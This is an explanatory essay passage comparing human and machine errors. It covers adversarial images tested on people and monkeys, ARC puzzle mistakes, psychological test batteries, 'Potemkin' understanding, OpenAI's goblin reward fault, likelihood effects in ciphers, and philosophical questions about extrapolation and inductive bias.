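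This is by far the strongest human effect, but these images are not much like the altered panda. A change of size 30 is visible, and it may add enough of the new animal to the picture that choosing that animal shouldn't count as a mistake. People still chose the intended animal 70% of the time when the starting image was random noise, which had no animal to misperceive. In those cases, the alteration itself must have produced something that looked like the animal.

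Smaller changes are more informative. Changes made with the best network had to reach a size of only 9 before people chose the intended animal more than 10% of the time, which suggests that human judgement starts to shift well before the picture becomes unrecognisable. People still needed changes about twice as large as another network of the same type did to be misled equally often.

### Neurons in the monkey brain

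A person's visual system might be quite unstable at earlier stages without this showing in their final answer. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for such instability in a macaque monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps recognize objects. They recorded from 21 sites, each possibly including several neurons, while the monkey saw images for 100 milliseconds each.

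They fitted a network to the responses at these sites, used it to design alterations, and showed the altered images to the monkey. They then used the results to improve the network, and repeated the process over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest alterations, of size 1, grew by a factor of 2.7.

The researchers compared each change in a site's response with that site's normal variation between photographs, because chance is not a useful standard for a neuron. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The sites' true sensitivity could only be higher than measured, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of the monkey's brain.

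Each site responds more strongly to some kinds of image than to others. On average, an alteration of size 4 made a site respond as strongly to a non-preferred image as to a preferred one. At size 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the site's preferred category. The altered images did not usually look like that category. In a separate test of alterations of size 1, 50 people judged whether two images were identical and were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

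Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended this to three monkeys with more precise control. In each experiment, they tried to change the activity of about ten neural sites in a chosen pattern, using nearly invisible image changes. In one example, a site that normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second reached an average of 514, while other sites changed little. The method worked about as well when the monkeys saw a sequence of views for 180 milliseconds each, as if their eyes were moving around a scene.

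So monkey neurons, like artificial networks, can respond strongly to a barely visible change. Neither study tested whether the monkeys saw a different object, so the effect on perception is unknown. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than people think, or that the brain corrects the errors by combining many neurons or at a later stage. Gaziv and colleagues raise a third possibility, that many different patterns of activity correspond to the same experience. Most of these disturbances may not affect a monkey's judgement, whereas a network's label depends directly on the activity in its late layers.

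*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that random variation like that of real neurons also made vision and hearing networks harder to fool, although there was a trade-off with accuracy on normal inputs.

### Robust networks still disagree with people

Despite these experiments, adversarial training may not make a network see as people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaques and found that the training did not make networks more similar to the monkeys. The networks had a similarity of 0.27 to the monkeys' visual areas, slightly lower than that of ordinary networks. Those with similar training had a similarity of 0.69 to each other.

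Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), tested people's judgements more directly. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two adversarially trained networks strongly disagreed, for example where one labelled the picture a lion and the other a race car. They made 1,008 such images with four networks. With no time limit, 60 people chose between the two networks' labels, so chance was 50%. There was no original photograph, so there was no size of change to measure.

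Each network agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the images designed to split it from another network. These scores are less bad than they sound, because exactly one of the two networks agreed with whichever label a person picked, so the average over the four networks had to be 50%. A network that judged these images as people do could still have scored around 86%, with the others falling below half, but none of the four stood out.

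The comparison with 17 other adversarially trained networks doesn't have this problem, because they played no part in making the images. Those networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The hybrid pictures were new to people too, yet people mostly sorted them the same way, so this gap is better evidence of a difference in inductive bias than a failure on images that are unfamiliar only to the network.

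The 17 networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so the result is not evidence that machines share a single way of seeing. Reznik and colleagues had also searched for images on which networks disagree. Nobody had done the same search for people, and it might have found pictures on which two people disagree just as sharply.

### Searching without access to the brain

An attacker with access to a network's weights can calculate its gradient, which gives the effect of every colour value on the output at once. Nobody can do this for a brain. A researcher could change one value at a time and ask a person about each image, but at one image per second, the 150,528 values in a standard image would take about 42 hours. That would complete one step of the search, and Gaziv and colleagues used at least 200 steps for each image. The answers would also be nearly useless, because a person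 gives a label and not a probability to several decimal places.

Researchers therefore attack a network and hope that the result transfers. People may resist these attacks partly because the network is a poor substitute for the brain. The contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained networks is good evidence for this, because people seemed immune to changes of a given size until researchers used adversarially trained networks to design them. The monkey experiments also support this explanation. Gaziv and colleagues tested their method on a simulated monkey built from units of the same network they used to design the alterations. Even when they used a huge set of images to match the network to the simulated monkey's responses, the alterations were five times less precise than predicted.

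There is also a theoretical reason to expect people to have undiscovered weaknesses. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument that any classifier of images with very many pixels, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it makes some errors on ordinary noise. People do make such errors, but the argument doesn't imply that the same images will fool both people and networks.

Lack of access can't easily explain the whole difference, however. The network that chose the intended image 85.3% of the time, compared with 52% for people, wasn't the one under attack either. It probably benefited from being similar to the attacked network, since networks tend to share designs and training data, but the gap is very large. The better search also found changes that people can see and make sense of. None of these experiments found an invisible change that makes an unhurried person confidently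 call a panda a gibbon, whereas such changes are easy to find for ordinary networks.

A more direct search on people may be possible. Guo and colleagues propose testing human recognition with repeated rounds of attack, as they did with neurons. The search by Reznik and colleagues needed no gradients. It adjusted only 130 numbers that control an image generator, so it evaluated at most about 11,000 images per run. One volunteer could judge that many images over several days. A person's answers would be much coarser than a network's, so the search might fail, but a success would show what kinds of images a person misjudges.

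### Visual illusions

Visual illusions are a well-known class of systematic errors in human vision. In the checker-shadow illusion, a square in shadow looks much lighter than a square outside the shadow, although both are the same grey. The visual system allows for the shadow, which normally helps people judge the colour of a surface. The illusion persists however long people look, and even after they have checked that the greys match.

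Illusions are therefore better evidence than the brief-glimpse experiments that human vision can be stubbornly wrong. They also weaken the common inference from adversarial images that strange failures reveal alien concepts. The mechanism behind the shadow illusion produces correct judgements every day, but can still give an absurd answer on a carefully arranged picture. If a strange failure that comes from the same mechanism as a system's successes were always a sign of alien concepts, human vision would count as alien too.

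Adversarial images are only partly comparable to human visual illusions. Elsayed and colleagues note that illusions don't generally look like small alterations of natural photographs, and that researchers don't find them by optimizing against a learned system. Most famous illusions concern brightness, length or motion, and people can still tell what object they are looking at, whereas an adversarial image can change a network's answer from one object to an unrelated one.

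People can also recognize that an illusion is misleading them. Someone who covers the rest of the checkerboard can see that the two greys match, and will then say so even though the squares still look different on the full board. An image classifier has no separate judgement that could overrule its first answer. Amateurs have the same advantage over KataGo when they count a ring's liberties, and it may partly explain why people resist altered photographs when they have time to think.

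## Strange behaviour on ordinary inputs

Visual illusions and altered photographs are specially arranged pictures, but language models also respond oddly to plain requests, such as to write a short poem or name a colour. If a system behaves strangely on inputs much like its training data, unfamiliar inputs can't fully explain the behaviour. That doesn't make the behaviour alien, because people make many mistakes on ordinary inputs too, and developers can accidentally train a strange habit into a model.

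### Wrong answers to grid puzzles

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. A common wrong answer is to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

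In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the rule behind each wrong answer. For each puzzle, they had a program that carries out the correct rule, written in a small language with 160 basic operations, such as rotating a grid or finding the rarest colour. They gave a language model this program and a wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. It made 15 attempts, with a limit of two, four or eight changed lines. They then deleted any lines that no longer affected the output, ran each new program, and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer, allowing up to two squares to differ on all but the smallest grids.

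The human answers came from a collection of attempts by more than 1,700 people, without probable misclicks, blank grids and copies of the puzzle's own grids. The machine answers came from two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers ran the second at three levels of reasoning effort, which affect how much it writes before answering. On the 400 puzzles that they gave to the models, the results were:

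| Solver | Correct answers | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening of the program (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3 |

On a second set of puzzles, which only people attempted, the method reproduced 46.2% of the wrong answers.

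The last column measures oversimplification. The method tends to shorten programs whether an answer is right or wrong, because changing one line can make others unnecessary. LeGris and colleagues therefore also ran it on correct answers. In the human comparison, programs became 5.2% shorter for correct answers and 19.1% shorter for people's wrong answers, a difference of 13.9 percentage points. The machine figures cover only puzzles on which people and both models, at every setting, made errors, so they aren't strictly comparable with the human figure.

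Some errors by people and models also came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. Such rules accounted for about 21% of the human errors that the method could reproduce. For the models, the share ranged from 20% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort to 40% for Qwen3.5-27B. The most common error for both was to base the answer on the wrong property, such as a shape's position when the rule depended on how common the shape was.

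GPT-OSS-120B's results suggest that unfamiliarity doesn't explain all these errors. The model's accuracy nearly tripled between the lowest and highest levels of reasoning effort, but its weights, its training and the puzzles were the same throughout, so the puzzles can't have become more familiar. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models stop searching once they find a rule that seems good enough, and that models stop at simpler rules when they have less room to reason.

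They also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by counting which operations each reconstructed program had gained or lost. The classifiers got an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69, meaning that, given one human error and one machine error on the same puzzle, they would pick out the machine's about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing. For Qwen3.5-27B alone, the AUC was 0.58 to 0.61, not reliably better than guessing. Errors from the less accurate settings of GPT-OSS-120B were easier to tell from human errors, with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.77. So the models that solved more puzzles than people also made errors that were harder to distinguish from human ones.

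This is some of the best evidence that machine errors can be ordinary in human terms, but it covers only about half of them. The method searches near the correct rule and can replace lines but not add any, so it would tend to miss rules more elaborate than the correct one. Any model errors that came from alien rules would probably be in the half it could not reproduce. About half of people's errors are also unexplained. Even when a program reproduces an answer, it may not be the rule the solver used, since the method typically found two different programs for each human error.

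People and models also found different puzzles hard. People's success rates on the puzzles correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the models and settings. People more often left out a drawing or colouring step, while the models more often added needless arithmetic. LeGris and colleagues think people and models may have different inductive biases, even though their errors have much in common.

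### Humanlike effects with different errors

Psychologists often describe the mind through effects, such as making more mistakes when a distractor looks like the target. A model can show the same effect as people and still make very different errors. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open models and compared the results with published human data.

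In the 2-back task, letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. After G and V, another G is a match. People sometimes wrongly report a match for a lure, a letter that appeared recently but not two places earlier. Like people, models reported matches more often for lures than for other letters that didn't match. But they reported a match for 32.8% of those other letters, compared with 7.1% for people. They also barely distinguished real matches from lures. The rates at which they reported a match for the two differed by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 36.7 for people.

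The models could still read all the earlier letters, so forgetting can't explain this. They may have misunderstood the task, which Hou and colleagues note as a possible cause of such failures, or been biased towards answering "match". Size didn't reliably help, since seven of the nine largest models also made too many false alarms. Of the 32 models that did better than chance, only three reached 80% accuracy when matches and non-matches counted equally, and these were the only three in the study that wrote out their reasoning first.

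The Stroop test asks for the colour of a word's ink when the word may name another colour. In the text version, a label gave the ink colour. When the word and the colour disagreed, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, while the models' fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. Models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. Models with at least 27 billion parameters came much closer to people, so the extreme version of this failure may mostly reflect the weakness of small models.

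In another test, most of the models' odd bets showed little more than a preference for a label. The models sorted strings of letters by grammar and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. One of them, Gemma3 27B, sorted 86.7% of the strings correctly but always bet low, which in a person would suggest they had no idea how well they were doing. When Hou and colleagues labelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for.

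Similarly, the confidence that models stated in words was a poor guide to whether they were right. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 71% for people. For 41 of the models, the researchers could also use the probability that the model gave each answer option. These probabilities scored about 76%, slightly better than people's stated confidence, so they contained much of the information about which answers were right, but the models' stated confidence didn't reflect it.

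No people took the text versions, so some of the differences may come from the change of format. Hou and colleagues tested only open models, and all but three of the 54 had to answer immediately. The results are therefore a weak guide to the best models of late 2026, but they show that a shared effect alone does not establish a shared way of thinking.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Concepts such as "haiku" and "sunk cost" are common in training text, and models can define them very well. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that models still misuse these concepts in ways no person would. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't fit the scheme and, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

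The argument depends on how people misunderstand things. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables (the middle line should have 7) will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus, all in the same way. A few good questions can therefore reveal the misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions S a keystone. Let f(x) be 1 if someone's interpretation of the concept treats the example x as valid and 0 if it doesn't, and let f* be the correct interpretation. Any person whose answers agree with f* on all of S must also agree with it everywhere else. A model has Potemkin understanding if

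f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The model passes a test that would be enough to show that a person understands the concept, but it still doesn't have the concept right. The name comes from Potemkin's sham villages, which Goodfellow and colleagues also used as their image of a façade.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystones. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, their reported failure rates were 0.55 at recognizing examples and 0.40 at both writing and editing them.

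The first of these figures is twice the models' actual error rate, which was about 28%. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are, and halves all three figures. But Mancoridis and colleagues describe the scaling as applying to the recognition questions, so 40% is probably the real error rate for writing and editing.

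The post's more serious objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise a definition well enough to pass an exam and then can't apply it, so a correct definition doesn't reliably show understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether their tasks were too hard, but answered only with examples of mistakes that they believe no person who understood the concept would make. The correct answers to some of the tasks are also debatable. For the psychological biases, models had to classify 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. The critic still doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time, and counts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

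One of the paper's tests needs no human baseline. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example of that concept. GPT-4o contradicted its first answer about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 about 31%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so only about 2% of the time. A model with a consistent but alien version of the concept would have given matching answers, so frequent contradictions are evidence of confused concepts more than alien ones. DeepSeek-R1 could still have a stable misunderstanding despite its low rate, because it did worse than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, in a different self-checking test.

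In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) suggest how this kind of muddle could arise. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day, leave notes for one another and must return a single verdict. Research on the internals of models suggests that many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel, and that they can support, replace or drown out one another. The mechanisms that produce a definition may therefore differ from those that produce a poem. People's brains also do many things at once, but Queloz and Beckmann argue that people's abilities go together reliably enough for a good explanation to be a sign of wider competence. They argue that the same inference is risky with a model.

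If they are right, the models' procedures are nonhuman even where the concepts are familiar. But the failures could still come from unfamiliar inputs, because a concept may be common in the training text while some uses of it are rare. Definitions of a haiku appear in nearly the same words in many books and websites, while a request to finish a particular half-written haiku is probably new.

### Goblins and the training-fault explanation

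In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures appeared mostly as metaphors in otherwise normal answers. The habit became stronger in later models, and employees noticed it immediately when they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool.

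The main clue was an optional "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with that personality as without it. Part of the reason was the personality's instruction to use playful language. But goblin mentions had become more common from one model to the next, so the investigators suspected the training.

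In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same tasks without those words. Nobody had intended this, but training then made such answers more likely, as it normally does with answers that are rewarded.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins increased in that personality's answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI thinks that later training reinforced the habit. Developers often train a model further on its own answers, so mentions of goblins in one round of answers could make them more likely in the next. Investigators found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, and also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics.

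This suggests a third explanation of strange behaviour, an ordinary training fault in which developers accidentally reward something they don't want and the model learns it. The requests were ordinary, so unfamiliar inputs had little to do with it. The model's concept of a goblin also seems human, since it used goblins as playful metaphors much as a person might, only far too often. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an earlier case of faulty reward in 2016, in which a program in a boat game put collecting reward ahead of other measures of success.

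The three explanations can also overlap. Glitch tokens, for instance, are unfamiliar inputs, but often only because the tokenizer and the model were trained on different data.

If a training fault caused the behaviour, it should first appear where the reward applied, grow as training continues, and be absent from models trained without the fault. OpenAI's evidence fits the first two predictions well. The third is less certain because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI's report gives no results from a model trained entirely after it removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI had retired in March 2026, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor had. This supports the idea that the habit was by then part of the model and did not depend on the personality's instruction. For GPT-5.5 in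 Codex, OpenAI added an instruction, which Willison (2026) quotes, not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

Someone who holds the alien reading could still ask why rewarding one personality affected all the others. The goblins don't show whether the model generalized in an inhuman way, since actors and teachers also carry mannerisms from one setting into another. Researchers have begun to measure such effects more carefully. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by Apollo Research and collaborators from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common.

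### Predicting errors from the training task

Strange behaviour can come from training even when the developers make no mistake. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict each word of a text from the ones before it, which is called autoregression. McCoy, Yao and colleagues used this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) to predict errors before looking for them. They expected models to do better when the task, the input and especially the correct answer were common in text, even on tasks with a single right answer, where likelihood should not matter.

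They compared this approach to explaining features of the human body by its evolutionary past. Our ancestors walked on four legs, and the spine we inherited from them is prone to back pain now that we stand upright. A language model may have similar weaknesses because people use it for tasks other than prediction.

Their tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly confirmed the predictions. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words. The size of the shift also mattered, and a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not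 prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The same pattern appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

A simple calculation shows how the likelihood of an answer could interfere with decoding. Suppose a model decodes letters unreliably, so that its evidence favours the right sentence over a similar one by only 10 to 1. If the similar sentence is 50 times as common in text, then combining the two gives

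10 × 1/50 = 1/5

and the model prefers the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. If the right sentence is the more common one, the same tendency helps to correct slips in the decoding. The procedure that causes the failures therefore also contributes to the successes, as the alien reading predicts. But the failures occur where the answer or the task is rare, as the unfamiliar-input reading predicts.

The tendency can also affect a single word. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes a cipher whose correct solution is the nonsense phrase "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o described the method correctly and got the second word right, but turned the first into "ranker". People similarly read a misspelled word as the one they expected, although a person decoding one letter at a time would usually notice the difference.

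Developers train reasoning models to solve problems as well as to predict text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks. For example, it was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% for the first letter. But on the shift cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

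o1 also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely. For acronyms and ciphers it wrote far more for the rare version of the task, even though it was about equally accurate on both. Unusual tasks can therefore still be harder for a model that gets them right. Some effects on accuracy appeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder. With ordinary lists of words, o1 sorted about as well in reverse alphabetical order as in the normal order, but when all the words began with "i", it did substantially worse in reverse.

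*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still states that the likelihood of the answer affects reasoning models, but it relies on the o1 study. Newer models may decode these short messages almost perfectly, and a fair test would then need to use harder examples or measure how much reasoning each one takes.

Better instructions can also reduce the problem. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method in which a model works out a strategy for a task and turns it into instructions. The instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. If so, the models could already carry out the steps but didn't reliably do so without being told. McCoy and colleagues suggest a more thorough remedy, letting the model run code. A short program that shifts each letter by 12 places gives the right answer however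 unlikely the sentence is.

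## Whether unfamiliarity explains a failure or only renames it

McCoy and colleagues could predict GPT-4's mistakes because they had a measure of unfamiliarity that didn't depend on GPT-4. For example, ciphers that shift letters by 12 are rarer online than ciphers that shift them by 13. Researchers can also count how often glitch tokens and ring-shaped groups appear. An altered photograph has no obvious feature to count, and calling it unfamiliar only because the network got it wrong renames the failure without explaining it.

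### How far an altered photograph is from the training data

To say that an input is far from the training data, we need a measure of distance. The simplest one compares pixels. On the scale that Gaziv and colleagues used, two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. Changing every colour value in a photograph by one brightness level out of 255 moves it only

√150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 1.5

By this measure, an altered photograph of a panda is almost identical to the original, and a person would agree. If the original is close to the training photographs, so is the altered copy.

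We could instead measure unfamiliarity by how improbable an image is among natural photographs. The altered panda is very improbable because a camera would almost never produce its faint pattern, but a panda with random static of the same strength is also very improbable, and networks usually classify it correctly. The harmful pattern differs from the static because it pushes the image in directions to which the network is sensitive. So the altered panda is much further from other pandas than the static one, but only when we measure distance with the network's own features.

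The mathematical definition of extrapolation doesn't help much either. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, say that a network interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of its training examples, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. Otherwise it extrapolates. If each example is a single number, the hull is just the range from the lowest to the highest, and new examples nearly always fall inside. But an example with many numbers has many ways to be extreme. For points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training points is greater than about

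2^(d/2) / d

With 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 11 trillion points. With 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it gives a number with 459 digits, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

Balestriero and colleagues also checked real data, because photographs don't spread evenly through a ball. A standard network represents each ImageNet photograph with 512 numbers. When they compared photographs on 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, only 1% did. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also argues that learning from complex data requires extrapolation, even when the new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

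Networks classify most of these test images correctly, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in this sense doesn't indicate how well a network will generalize. If nearly every input requires extrapolation, extrapolation cannot explain why networks fail on only a few.

Perhaps failure depends on how far outside the hull an input lies. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the amount of extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited". *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that extrapolation can be stable even with infinitely many variables, given certain assumptions about the function to be learned. But judging how far an input lies outside the hull again requires a measure of distance, and the training data don't determine which assumptions a learner should make.

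### Goodman's riddle and the network's sense of similarity

Whether a word's definition has to mention a date depends on which words the speaker starts with. Goodman used this point to defend his word "grue" (green before some date or blue after it), which could seem like a trick because its definition mentions a date. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue before the date or green after it. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue before the date and bleen afterwards".

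As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains, the riddle is why we accept one prediction as legitimate and reject another that the data support equally well. Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched in our practices, but Buckner notes that this entrenchment might be a historical accident.

Preferring the simpler hypothesis doesn't solve the riddle, because which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) partly answers this by considering how the size of a hypothesis grows with the size of the learning problem. Translating between "green" and "grue" takes one short definition, which matters little in a very large problem. But two learners could still disagree about the next emerald.

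Neural networks face the same riddle. Suppose two numbers describe each image, one for shape and one for surface pattern, where 1 is typical of cats and 0 of dogs. Every cat in the training data is (1, 1) and every dog is (0, 0). A learner measures the distance between two images as

√(a × (difference in shape)² + b × (difference in pattern)²)

A new image has a cat's shape and a dog's pattern, so its coordinates are (1, 0). If a = 9 and b = 1, its distance is 1 from the cats and 3 from the dogs. If a = 1 and b = 9, the distances are reversed. Both learners sort the training images perfectly, and a million more images of the same two kinds would not show which one is right.

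To explain why an altered photograph of a panda fools a network but not a person, defenders of the unfamiliar-input reading have to say that the photograph is unfamiliar only to the network. Both may have seen plenty of ordinary pandas, so the difference must come largely from how they judge similarity. The explanation therefore assumes that the network has a nonhuman inductive bias, which is one of the claims of the alien reading.

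The problem is smaller for glitch tokens, because they really were rare and their untrained embeddings explain much of the failure. The rings are an intermediate case. They were rare at first, but after KataGo had trained on many of them, whether a new one counted as familiar depended on what KataGo treated as similar.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different picture, in which an altered photograph need not be far from anything. For each class they studied the set of all images to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident. They then measured in how many directions the samples varied:

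(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

D is the number of values in an image, and each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the result is 2. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues infer that the images a network would classify as "cat" fill nearly the whole space, so any photograph of a dog is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool.

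The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between networks and people. Random noise varies in every direction, and the samples may have kept much of that variation. People would also call more images cats than just real photographs of cats, since they can recognise a cat through light static. Still, the network confidently gave the label "cat" to images that look like noise to people, so the network and people generalise from similar photographs in different ways.

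A defender of the unfamiliar-input reading can accept all this and reply that biases differ only in degree. The two learners above both use shape and pattern but give them different weights. Training can also change a network's bias. Many image networks call a cat with an elephant's skin texture an elephant, but Firestone (2020) recounts in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that networks learned to go by shape once researchers trained them on pictures whose texture no longer matched the object. It would be odd to call a bias an alien concept if different training pictures can remove it.

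This is a good reply for texture, but "grue" suggests that it doesn't always work. Green, blue and a date are familiar ideas, yet someone who expected emeralds to be grue would have a very strange concept. If Wu is right, KataGo's running sum is rather like this, since it differs from the real count of liberties mainly on rings. The important question is whether a learner corrects its concept after meeting cases where that concept and the human one differ, which KataGo only partly did.

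### Artefacts

Researchers have tended to treat the features that Ilyas and colleagues studied as either real patterns or noise. Buckner suggests that some may instead be artefacts, regular patterns produced by the interaction between the world and the method used to observe it. Such a feature might be useful to a network without being a fact about the world or a sign of an alien concept.

Lens flare, for example, can add bright discs to a photograph taken towards the sun. The discs carry information about the light's position and strength, but their appearance also depends on the lens. Someone who knew nothing about cameras could mistake them for objects in the scene, while a photographer can use them to work out where the sun was.

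Buckner gives a personal example, in which sunlight flickering through a particular forest in Germany reliably triggered a visual migraine aura, a jagged, shimmering shape that spreads across the field of vision. Buckner had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted being in that forest, even though it wasn't a property of the forest.

A mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. The sum

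(4/π) × (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …)

approximates a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1. Near each jump, the sum of a large but finite number of these waves overshoots and reaches about 1.18. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't get rid of it. The overshoot is a good guide to where the signal jumps and a bad guide to how high it is. Buckner suggests that it could help someone measure the timing of heartbeats, but that taking it for the heart's true voltage when setting a pacemaker could lead to serious mistakes.

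If some of a network's odd features are artefacts, they could be useful on ordinary photographs and misleading on altered ones. Once researchers understood how an artefact arises, they could remove it or use it safely. For example, engineers traced the checkerboard patterns in early AI-generated images to the size of the steps in which the network built up the picture, and then found a way to reduce them.

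The term "artefact" is hard to define in general. If it means an unwanted by-product, then whether something is an artefact depends on what someone wants. Lens flares are usually unwanted, but the director J.J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with them on purpose. A pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't see it, either, since birds see real colours that we can't.

Buckner proposes classifying these features and finding out which design choices produce each kind. Goh had begun this work by describing features that mix a useful, robust signal with a useless, fragile one. A network could always replace such a mixture with its useful part, so Buckner thinks we may treat the mixture as an unwanted artefact.

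Buckner also proposes testing whether changing the pattern changes anything in the world. Migraine medicine may remove an aura without changing the trees the patient is looking at. If scientists could produce a particular protein fold by controlling a pattern that a network had found, the pattern would be more than an artefact. The test is less useful for photographs, because editing a picture of a frog doesn't change the frog, whether the edit is to a faint pattern or to the frog's outline.

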